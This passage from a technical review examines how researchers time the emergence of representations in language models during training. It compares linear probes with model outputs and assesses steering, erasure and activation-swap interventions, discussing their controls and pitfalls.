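| Task | Output, 405,000 parameters | Probe | Output, 85 million parameters | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse five digits | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Sort five digits | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Compare two-digit numbers | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
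| Parity of six bits | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The model's column counts only fully correct answers, while the probe's column gives credit for each correct token. A probe that gets 75% of digits right, with independent errors, gets a two-digit answer right 56% of the time and a three-digit answer 42% of the time. The small model got 43% of addition answers right, so the difference in scoring could explain nearly all of the gap. It explains less of the gap for reversal, where 83% accuracy per digit would still give 39% accuracy on all five digits.

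Comparison and parity have a stranger problem. The models write their answers letter by letter, as LESS or GREATER and ODD or EVEN. Once the first letter is there, the rest of the word follows. Suppose a probe guesses the first letter at random and gets the others right from the letters before them. It makes half an error per answer, and the answers average 5.5 letters for comparison (ignoring ties) and 3.5 for parity. If every letter counts equally, its accuracy is

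comparison: 1 − 0.5/5.5 = 0.91

parity: 1 − 0.5/3.5 = 0.86

Billa's probes scored only slightly higher than this, so most of their apparent lead on these two tasks may be spelling.

Billa gives no table of scores for untrained networks, but acknowledges in a caption that probes can score highly with random weights, particularly on comparison, and attributes this to the probe's capacity to learn. Without those scores, the size of the gap can't show that the network had learned anything. An increase in probe accuracy during training would be better evidence. Billa does report that for addition, multiplication and sorting, probe accuracy in the smallest model improved 3 to 11 times as much in the deeper layer as in the shallower one. This suggests that training built something useful, but a ratio doesn't show how much accuracy improved or when.

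*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) recommends using a random network and the raw input as baselines in any study that treats linear decodability as evidence of learning. For Billa's tasks, the raw input should include the part of the answer already written, which would expose the spelling problem.

### When the output has a harder task

A probe can also succeed before the model's own output because only the model has to understand a question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to its activations for one of them. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered, and trained a probe to identify that sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Chance accuracy is 11.1%.

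After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model's own answers were exactly at chance. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model's answers scored 89.6%. The probe was trained on 288 labelled trials, whereas the model was given an unusual question with no examples. Early in training, the model may have failed simply because it could not yet interpret the question.

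Part of the probe's lead over the model's own output again comes from what the probe can read in the untrained network. At step 0 the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, because even random attention layers pass traces of a large disturbance on to later tokens. The gap also depended on the layer where Rubin and colleagues added the vector. In the finished model, it was about 10 points for layer 0 and 45 points for layer 6, so a single gap doesn't measure how well a model can report such changes.

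### Information in the logits

Ravulapalli and Chadha, in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple example of how a wrong answer can hide information that did reach the output. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state R be equal to Z. The readout produces two logits:

S = (0, Z − 2)

The second logit is −2 or −1, so the first is always larger and the model always answers 0. A probe on R gives the right label every time the model is wrong. The second logit still determines Z exactly, so the probe's success on these errors doesn't show that the readout lost information about Z. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would make every answer correct.

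In general, if Ẑ is the model's answer, the remaining uncertainty about Z satisfies

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Some information is lost in the readout, and more is lost by reporting only the largest logit. Comparing a probe with the model's answers combines the two losses.

To separate them, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 candidate answers. They used the binding task, in which Pythia-1.4B has to recall which of six obligations belongs to an entity, and tested the decoders on differently worded prompts. These are the results where the model's own answer was wrong:

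| Step | Errors | Accuracy from state | Accuracy from logits | Advantage of state in log loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 0.047 | 0.026 | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 0.140 | 0.181 | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) |

At the last checkpoint, the hidden state had no detectable advantage over the logits. At step 1,000 it did much worse, even though it contains at least as much information, since the model computes the logits from it. Its decoder probably overfitted and made confident mistakes, because the state has many more coordinates than the 25 logits and there were only 20 fitting examples per answer.

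The late result is weak evidence that the readout preserves everything, because neither decoder worked well. If the model's wrong answer came from the list, guessing among the other five obligations would be right 20% of the time. In a separate analysis of the same model, a probe at a selected layer was right on 95% of the model's errors, so the probe's lead evidently depends a lot on the layer or the wording.

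A second test gives clearer results. Six models had to track the value of a variable through Python programs. When the models answered incorrectly, probes recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the available values, but they never did better than the logits. A researcher who looked only at the models' answers would have wrongly concluded that the hidden states contained information missing from the logits.

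### Estimating the delay

Ravulapalli and Chadha also estimated the delay directly, using every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The probe's accuracy on the binding task rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's own accuracy reached 0.610. The estimated lag between the two onsets was 0.061 decades, where one decade is a factor of ten in training steps. The output's onset therefore came at about 1.15 times the training step of the probe's onset. The 95% interval runs from −0.100 to 0.212 decades, or from 0.79 to 1.63 times, so the output could also have come first.

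A second problem with the estimate is that the probe already exceeded the guessing baseline of 0.167 at the first checkpoint, which hides its onset. The true lag could therefore be longer than estimated. Pythia's public checkpoints start at step 0, so the probe may even have beaten the baseline before training, in which case its "onset" would not be evidence of learning. Ravulapalli and Chadha claim only that the probe's accuracy rose faster and ended higher, with the gap growing by 0.179 per decade, and make no claim about which came first.

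### A grammar with predictable stages

Probes and behaviour agree much better in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026). Parley generated sentences from an artificial grammar. A starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and after three rounds the result is a string of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols, and the expansion rules are random. A transformer is given every token except the last, which it has to predict. It never receives the hidden symbols, or latents, that produced the tokens.

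Because Parley knew the grammar's statistics, it was possible to calculate how low the loss can go with a given amount of knowledge. Suppose the model knows that the last three tokens came from one symbol. The first two then leave two possible last tokens on average, for a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it can't tell whether the last two or the last three tokens belong together, the loss is about

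ln 2 + ¾ ln 2 = 1.21

To get from 1.21 to 0.69, the model has to recognise that the three tokens before the final group also form a group. Each later drop requires symbols that cover more of the sentence. The test sentences all had 27 tokens, and the loss fell in steps close to the calculated values:

| Stage | Checkpoint probed | Hidden symbol newly needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | None |
| 1b | 16,384 | The one behind tokens 22–24 |
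| 2 | 262,144 | The one behind tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | The higher-level one behind tokens 1–9 |

Parley fitted fresh linear probes at these four checkpoints, on 32,768 sentences each. Each symbol became decodable at the stage that needed it.

The experiment didn't include a probe on an untrained network, but the early checkpoints provide a similar control, because the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of examples, couldn't recover the later symbols from their activations. The random rules also make it hard for a linear probe to compute the missing step itself, since a weighted sum of separate tokens can't reproduce a random table of three-token combinations.

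According to Parley's theory, the model can't reach the lower loss without information about the hidden symbols, so its behaviour independently confirms that the information is there. The other comparisons lack this confirmation. The timing is still coarse, since each checkpoint has 8 to 16 times as many training steps as the one before. A symbol could have become decodable thousands of steps before the loss fell, and the results at these four checkpoints would be the same.

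### Controls that separate the readings

Before comparing the curves, researchers should score the probe and the output on the same examples and in the same way, for instance by requiring whole answers from both. These tests can then help decide whether the network had learned the missing step:

| Test | If the network had learned the step | If the probe supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the same probe at step 0 | The score is near the floor | The lead is already there |
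| Test on new words, numbers or sentence structures | The probe still works | Its score falls sharply |
| Fit probes for an altered rule, as Jin and Rinard did | The real rule is easier to decode | Both rules are about equally easy |

The step-0 test is the easiest to run, and it is enough to reject the number-comparison gap as evidence of early learning. It can't show whether the agreement result reflects early learning of the rule, because the network may have learned which nouns are plural before it learned the rule. Testing that requires new sentence structures or an altered rule, such as a verb that agrees with the second noun. If probes learn the altered rule just as easily at step 512, the network has probably stored the number of both nouns but not which one the verb should agree with.

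If the network passes these tests, a decoder on the logits can show whether the answer reached the output. The decoder should use only the candidate answers' logits, because with all 50,000 it could reconstruct most of the hidden state and compute the missing step itself. For two candidates, a threshold fitted to the difference between their logits is enough, and it would correct a constant preference for "is". If the threshold brings the output up to the probe's accuracy, the probe led only because the output was miscalibrated. If it doesn't, readout swaps and changes to the readout's learning rate can test whether the readout was the cause.

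Measuring any remaining delay for agreement in Pythia would require rerunning the start of training and saving the model about every 20 steps between steps 256 and 1,000.

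## Interventions at each checkpoint

A probe can decode a property perfectly from a network's activations even if the network's output doesn't depend on that property. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can push the activations along a probe's direction (steering), remove that direction (erasure) or copy in activations from another input (swapping). Repeating an intervention at every checkpoint gives a curve of causal effect over training, which can also be wrong about timing, but for different reasons than a curve of probe accuracy.

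### Steering along a probe direction

At each checkpoint, the steps are:

1. Fit a linear probe and scale its weights to a direction ŵ of length 1.
2. Run new inputs and record the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Run the inputs again, adding λŵ to the activation at the probed layer and position. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Average the change in the margin.
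5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random directions of the same length.

Pushing in random directions shows how much any push of that size disturbs the output. Pushing towards a chosen wrong answer also helps. If that repairs as many errors as a push towards the right answer, the edit is only moving the model off its first choice. The researcher should also steer on inputs that the model already answers correctly, because an edit can break as many answers as it repairs.

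For a small push, the change in the margin is roughly the dot product of the push with the margin's gradient g. The probe's direction, at an angle θ to g, changes the margin by λ‖g‖ cos θ. Random directions in d dimensions change it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of λ‖g‖/√d. The effect in standard deviations is therefore

z = √d · cos θ

The strength λ cancels out, so a moderately stronger push doesn't make the result more significant. With the 2,048 dimensions of Pythia-1.4B, any angle below about 87.5 degrees gives z > 2. A significant effect can therefore be tiny, so the raw change in the margin should be reported alongside the z-score.

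A direction that is good for reading a property can be useless for steering it. Suppose a property y is +1 or −1, and two coordinates hold y + n and n, where n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers y exactly. If the later layers use the sum, y + 2n, the output depends on y. But steering along the probe's direction raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum and the output stay the same. Raising only the first coordinate, as a change in y would, changes the output.

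### Readable from step 1,000 but hardly steerable

For *Lagged Coupling*, Xun also steered the six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at all eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. There were four families of tasks. One was a plain contrast between answers, and the others added distractors, a competing learned preference or interference from related but wrong structure. Xun followed three "tracks":

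| Track | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal readability | AUROC of a linear probe | At least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 |
| Behavioural readability | AUROC of the model's own margin | Rises slowly, for example from 0.52 to 0.91 in the 12B model |
| Causal effect | Change in the margin after a push of length 1, compared with random pushes | Within 2 standard deviations of random in 43 of 48 combinations of size and checkpoint |

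Behavioural readability generally rose later in larger models, and the 12B model passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. No model showed a lasting causal effect. Of the five significant results, four were negative, meaning the push made the right answer less likely, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive result came from the 12B model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and it had disappeared by step 16,000. Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable, and that the delay doesn't shrink with size.

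Xun calls the reading direction "frozen", but the method trains a new logistic probe for each model, checkpoint and task. Only the procedure for finding and applying a direction stayed fixed, so the results can't show whether one particular direction gained influence during training.

About two of 48 results would be significant by chance, so five is not many. The cluster of early negative effects is more convincing, but the size of the push may explain part of that cluster. In the 12B model, the activations' typical component along the probe's direction was 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 was therefore 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. The early pushes may have taken the activations far outside their normal range, while the late ones may have been too weak to change the model's answer. However, Xun tried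 other strengths and found no response in the null cases.

The test was also least sensitive in the larger models, which matter most to the claim about size. Pushing along the direction never changed the margin by more than 0.016 in any model, while random pushes typically changed it by 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. The ratio of the effect to the typical component stays below 0.11%, but this doesn't show that the model increasingly ignores the direction, as Xun concludes. The effect is too small to measure and the component grows, so the ratio would be small whether or not the model ignores the direction.

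Xun preregistered two hypotheses about how onset shifts with model size and with training time, but the results were inconclusive for both. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Before running any experiments, Xun also compared the checkpoint files and found that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step labels, so any curve based on those files would have been flat.

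### Repairing errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha got much larger effects from steering the same family of models. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, they used the binding task, in which the model must recall which obligation belongs to an entity. They added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the probe's weights for the model's answer towards its weights for a target answer. The target was either the true answer or the probe's prediction. Using the probe's prediction means the edit needs no correct labels when it is applied, and it does nothing if the probe agrees with the model.

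These are the numbers of errors that each edit repaired:

| Model | Step | Errors | True target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

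At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's target lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on all 400 trials from 0.255 to 0.238. If it repaired 56 errors, it must also have made about 63 of the 102 correct answers wrong. At the last step, steering raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753, which implies that it made only about two correct answers wrong. A curve of repaired errors alone would not show this difference.

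Steering towards the probe's target can improve because the probe picks the right target more often, or because the model responds better to steering towards the right target. Suppose steering repairs 20 of 100 errors. The probe may have picked the right target for 20 of the 100 errors, with steering working every time, or for 40, with steering working half the time. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of whether the target was correct and whether steering worked on each trial, which the saved totals don't contain.

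For Pythia-1.4B, the totals limit how often the probe's target could have been correct. When it is correct, steering towards it is the same edit as steering towards the true target, so the results are the same. At step 8,000, the true target repaired 183 more errors than the probe's target did, so the probe was right on at most 115 of the 298 errors (39%). At the last step, it was right on at least 174 of 271 (64%), provided that steering towards a wrong answer never produces the right one. Under that assumption, the probe's targets were correct more often at the last step than at step 8,000. The same reasoning doesn't show whether the targets improved for Pythia-6.9B.

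The results for the true target are also ambiguous. Its success rate in Pythia-1.4B rose from 3% to 80% between steps 1,000 and 8,000. The model may have become more sensitive, or the probe's weights, which both edits use, may have become better directions. The chosen layer also changed between checkpoints.

Ravulapalli and Chadha steered code models that had to give a variable's final value in a real Python program. Their control with wrong targets failed, because steering towards wrong values also repaired errors in every model. In the clearest case, steering towards the decoded value repaired 49% of errors and steering towards a wrong value repaired 33%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the target.

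### Erasing a direction and refitting the probe

Erasure asks whether the model gets worse without the property. For a probe that computes w · h + b, the smallest edit that leaves it undecided is

h′ = h − ((w · h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

After a probe's direction is erased from the model's activations, that probe gives both labels a probability of one half, but a new probe may still succeed. Suppose the label y is 1 or -1, one coordinate is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another is y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best linear probe, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1, is right 87% of the time. Erasing its direction reduces its accuracy to 50%, but a new probe trained on what remains is right 65% of the time. If the model's output doesn't change after such an erasure, the model may be using the remaining information about the label.

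The remedy is to erase the directions the probe found, train a new probe, and check that it fails before looking at the model's output. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports this test on a fully trained Othello-GPT. Linear probes for each square, trained on the output of the sixth layer, scored 99.4% with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The researchers removed the two directions that distinguish the three states and trained a new probe on the same 50,000 games. It scored 33%, and they conclude that the network has only one linear representation of the board.

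The 33% is suspiciously low because nearly half of the squares are empty on average over a whole game. A probe that always answers "empty" should do better, unless the score gives the three states equal weight. The result still makes a second linear copy of the board unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one. Erasing and refitting also don't show by themselves whether the network uses the board.

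To date when a network uses a property, researchers would repeat both halves of the test at every checkpoint. A network might start with one copy of the property and later develop a backup. Erasing a single direction would then have a large effect early in training and a small one later, which would look as if the network had stopped using the property.

### Features learned before the loss falls

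Erasure has also provided evidence about features that form before performance improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems, including binary addition and finding a path through a graph. On many of them, the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Linear probes could predict some intermediate results, such as the carry bit in addition, before the drop. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

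In most of their curves, each point is the end of a separate training run of a fixed-size model, with more computation used in each successive run. One figure instead tracks checkpoints within single runs, and quiet features appear there too.

Naidu and colleagues then erased some of these features and measured the model's loss:

| Task and feature | Nothing erased | Feature erased | Random direction erased |
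|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits: carry | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Addition, 16 bits: next bit of first number | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Addition, 32 bits: next bit of first number | 0.000 | 0.789 | 0.000 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits: carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search: queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

These models had already learned or nearly learned their tasks. The results show that a trained model needs most of these features, but not that a model uses them while its loss is still flat. Erasure is poorly suited to testing that, because a model that still performs near chance has little performance to lose. Many of the quiet features also again became harder to decode in the models trained with the most computation, perhaps because those models had learned other representations.

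### Matching brackets

A variable can also be easy to decode yet seem to play no part in the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The probes predicted how many brackets were open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure (the distance). By step 5,000 of 500,000, the depth probe's score and the model's attention to the correct opening bracket had both levelled off.

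Sharma and colleagues then intervened on finished models. Erasing the depth directions had no effect on harder versions of the task. Removing 8 of the 64 dimensions, chosen using the distance probe, lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 0.015, while removing 8 random dimensions lowered it by 0.485. Blocking attention from each closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

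They conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not necessary. However, in another of their experiments, removing the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, cut attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 or more. The results probably differ because of where they intervened. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has retrieved the bracket. If the erasure was at the same point, it came too late to affect the retrieval, so the model may use these directions earlier.

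The layer that did the computation also differed between training runs. One model solved the bracket task with attention in its first layer instead of its second. In a similar experiment on verb agreement, blocking a connection in the second layer reduced three models to chance, but a fourth failed only when Sharma and colleagues blocked the first layer as well. An intervention at one fixed layer, like a probe, could therefore show when the computation moved between layers instead of when it first appeared.

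### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping uses activations that the network itself produced, so it needs no probe:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the property, such as "The author near the senators" (the base) and "The authors near the senators" (the source).
2. Run both and store their activations.
3. Run the base input again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the source's.
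4. Check whether the output moves towards the source's answer, here from "is" to "are".

To swap only one direction a, of length 1, one replaces the base activation h_b with

h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · a) a

where h_s is the source activation. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the share of swaps after which the network's output matches that of a proposed algorithm under the same swap. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use the change in log odds instead. If the model gives "is" four times the probability of "are" before the swap and a quarter of it afterwards, the score is log(4 × 4) = 2.77.

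Swaps can reveal causal influence where probes find little information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, probes on the patches containing objects could barely predict the count, but moving one such patch from a two-object image to a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but the same swap had no effect. These results compare layers of one finished network, but they suggest that a causal effect could also appear before decodability during training.

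Arora and colleagues mapped the effects of swaps across checkpoints of Pythia-1B. One task used pairs such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which continue with "any" and "some" respectively. At step 1,000, swaps mattered mainly at the first word and at "landed". By step 2,000, swaps at "has" also mattered in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 so did swaps at "that". Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanism forms in discrete stages. The maps support the order of these stages, but the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the maps can't show how sudden each stage was.

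### Learned swaps on untrained networks

Arora and colleagues used several methods to choose which direction to swap. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction so that swapping it makes the model give the source's answer. DAS produced the largest effects, but it produced some effect at every checkpoint, including in the untrained network. An onset rule applied to the DAS results could therefore return step 0.

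A powerful method such as DAS can find a direction that makes a model choose between even unrelated answers. CausalGym measures this by adapting control tasks, replacing the two real answers with the words "dog" and "give". In Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74 on the real tasks and a linear probe's direction scored 3.66. After subtracting the control scores, DAS had 3.34 and the probe 4.24. CausalGym reports these control results only for finished models of nine sizes, so they don't correct its maps from training checkpoints.

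A direct comparison is to swap the whole activation, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. For a small change Δ = h_s − h_b and gradient g, the whole swap changes the output by g · Δ, while the best single direction changes it by

½(g · Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖)

The best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole swap when the angle between g and Δ is 60 degrees, and 3.4 times when the angle is 80 degrees. Swapping the rest of the activation moves the output in the opposite direction, and DAS learns to leave that part out.

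This probably explains the effects at step 0. In an untrained network, g and Δ should be nearly perpendicular, so the whole swap has almost no effect. But the formula gives the best direction an effect of about ½‖g‖‖Δ‖, which with 2,048 dimensions would typically be more than 20 times the effect of the whole swap.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS scored two to three times as high as whole swaps in CausalGym's published results. They also found that the released code confused the positions of the base and source words, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this and reran five model sizes, DAS still scored above the whole swap on all 19. The main path that Arora and colleagues describe for "any" also held up in the finished Pythia-1B. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of a learned intervention's effect to the whole swap's effect at the same place. If the learned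 intervention has an effect where the whole swap has none, that effect isn't evidence that the network uses that place.

More flexible swaps make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the researcher transforms both activations with an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and transforms the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, this is ordinary DAS. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on φ, one can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task. The activations still identify the input, so φ can compute the algorithm's variable itself and then construct activations that produce the required output.

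The experiment used Pythia-410M and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An alignment map with eight nonlinear layers passed the swap test almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the untrained network. Maps with one or two layers reached that level later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose with the model's accuracy on the task. The apparent onset therefore depends on the type of map, just as the onset found by probing depends on the type of probe.

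The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The experiments show that learning one is sometimes possible, so running the same search on the untrained network is as important for learned swaps as it is for probes.

### Dormant pathways

Even a swap along one direction can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with one input x and three hidden units. The first and third units equal x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x and the first unit doesn't affect it.

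With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the source's output. The swap appears completely successful, even though it took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and used it to activate the second, which is never active in normal use.

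The paper suggests splitting a direction into the part that can affect the output and the part that can't, then repeating the swap with only the first part. If the effect survives, that is evidence against the illusion. One should also check how much activations on normal inputs vary along each part, since they hardly vary along a dormant one. At an early checkpoint, a dormant pathway could make the network appear to use a variable before it does.

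Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful and disputed that the pathway is dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz point to the original paper's results on a language model. A suspicious direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping that layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. That supports the original criticism. However, a residual stream direction considered faithful in the paper also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). An oversized effect is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a pathway is dormant.

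### When an early intervention fails

Suppose that a probe can decode a property at step 1,000, but steering, erasing and swapping it have no effect until step 10,000. The model may already have represented the property at step 1,000, before its later layers learned to use it. For example, a model that has learned to compute carry bits can't add correctly until it also learns to combine them with the other digits. In that case, the interventions show when the property began to affect the output, which is later than when the model first represented it.

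An intervention may also fail because the edit is too small for the activations at that checkpoint, follows a direction that only the probe uses, leaves a second copy of the property untouched, or targets one word when the network reads the property from several. Researchers can reduce these risks by scaling the edit to the activations, testing every layer, and refitting the probe after an erasure.

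Swapping every position of a layer at once is a way to check the code. In an ordinary transformer, with inputs of equal length, the output must then exactly match the source's output, even if the network is untrained, so any other result means the code is wrong. The size of the change in output also shows how much a swap could reveal. If changing "author" to "authors" in the input barely changes the model's preference between "is" and "are", swapping in the whole representation of the plural can't change it much either, however clearly that representation has formed.
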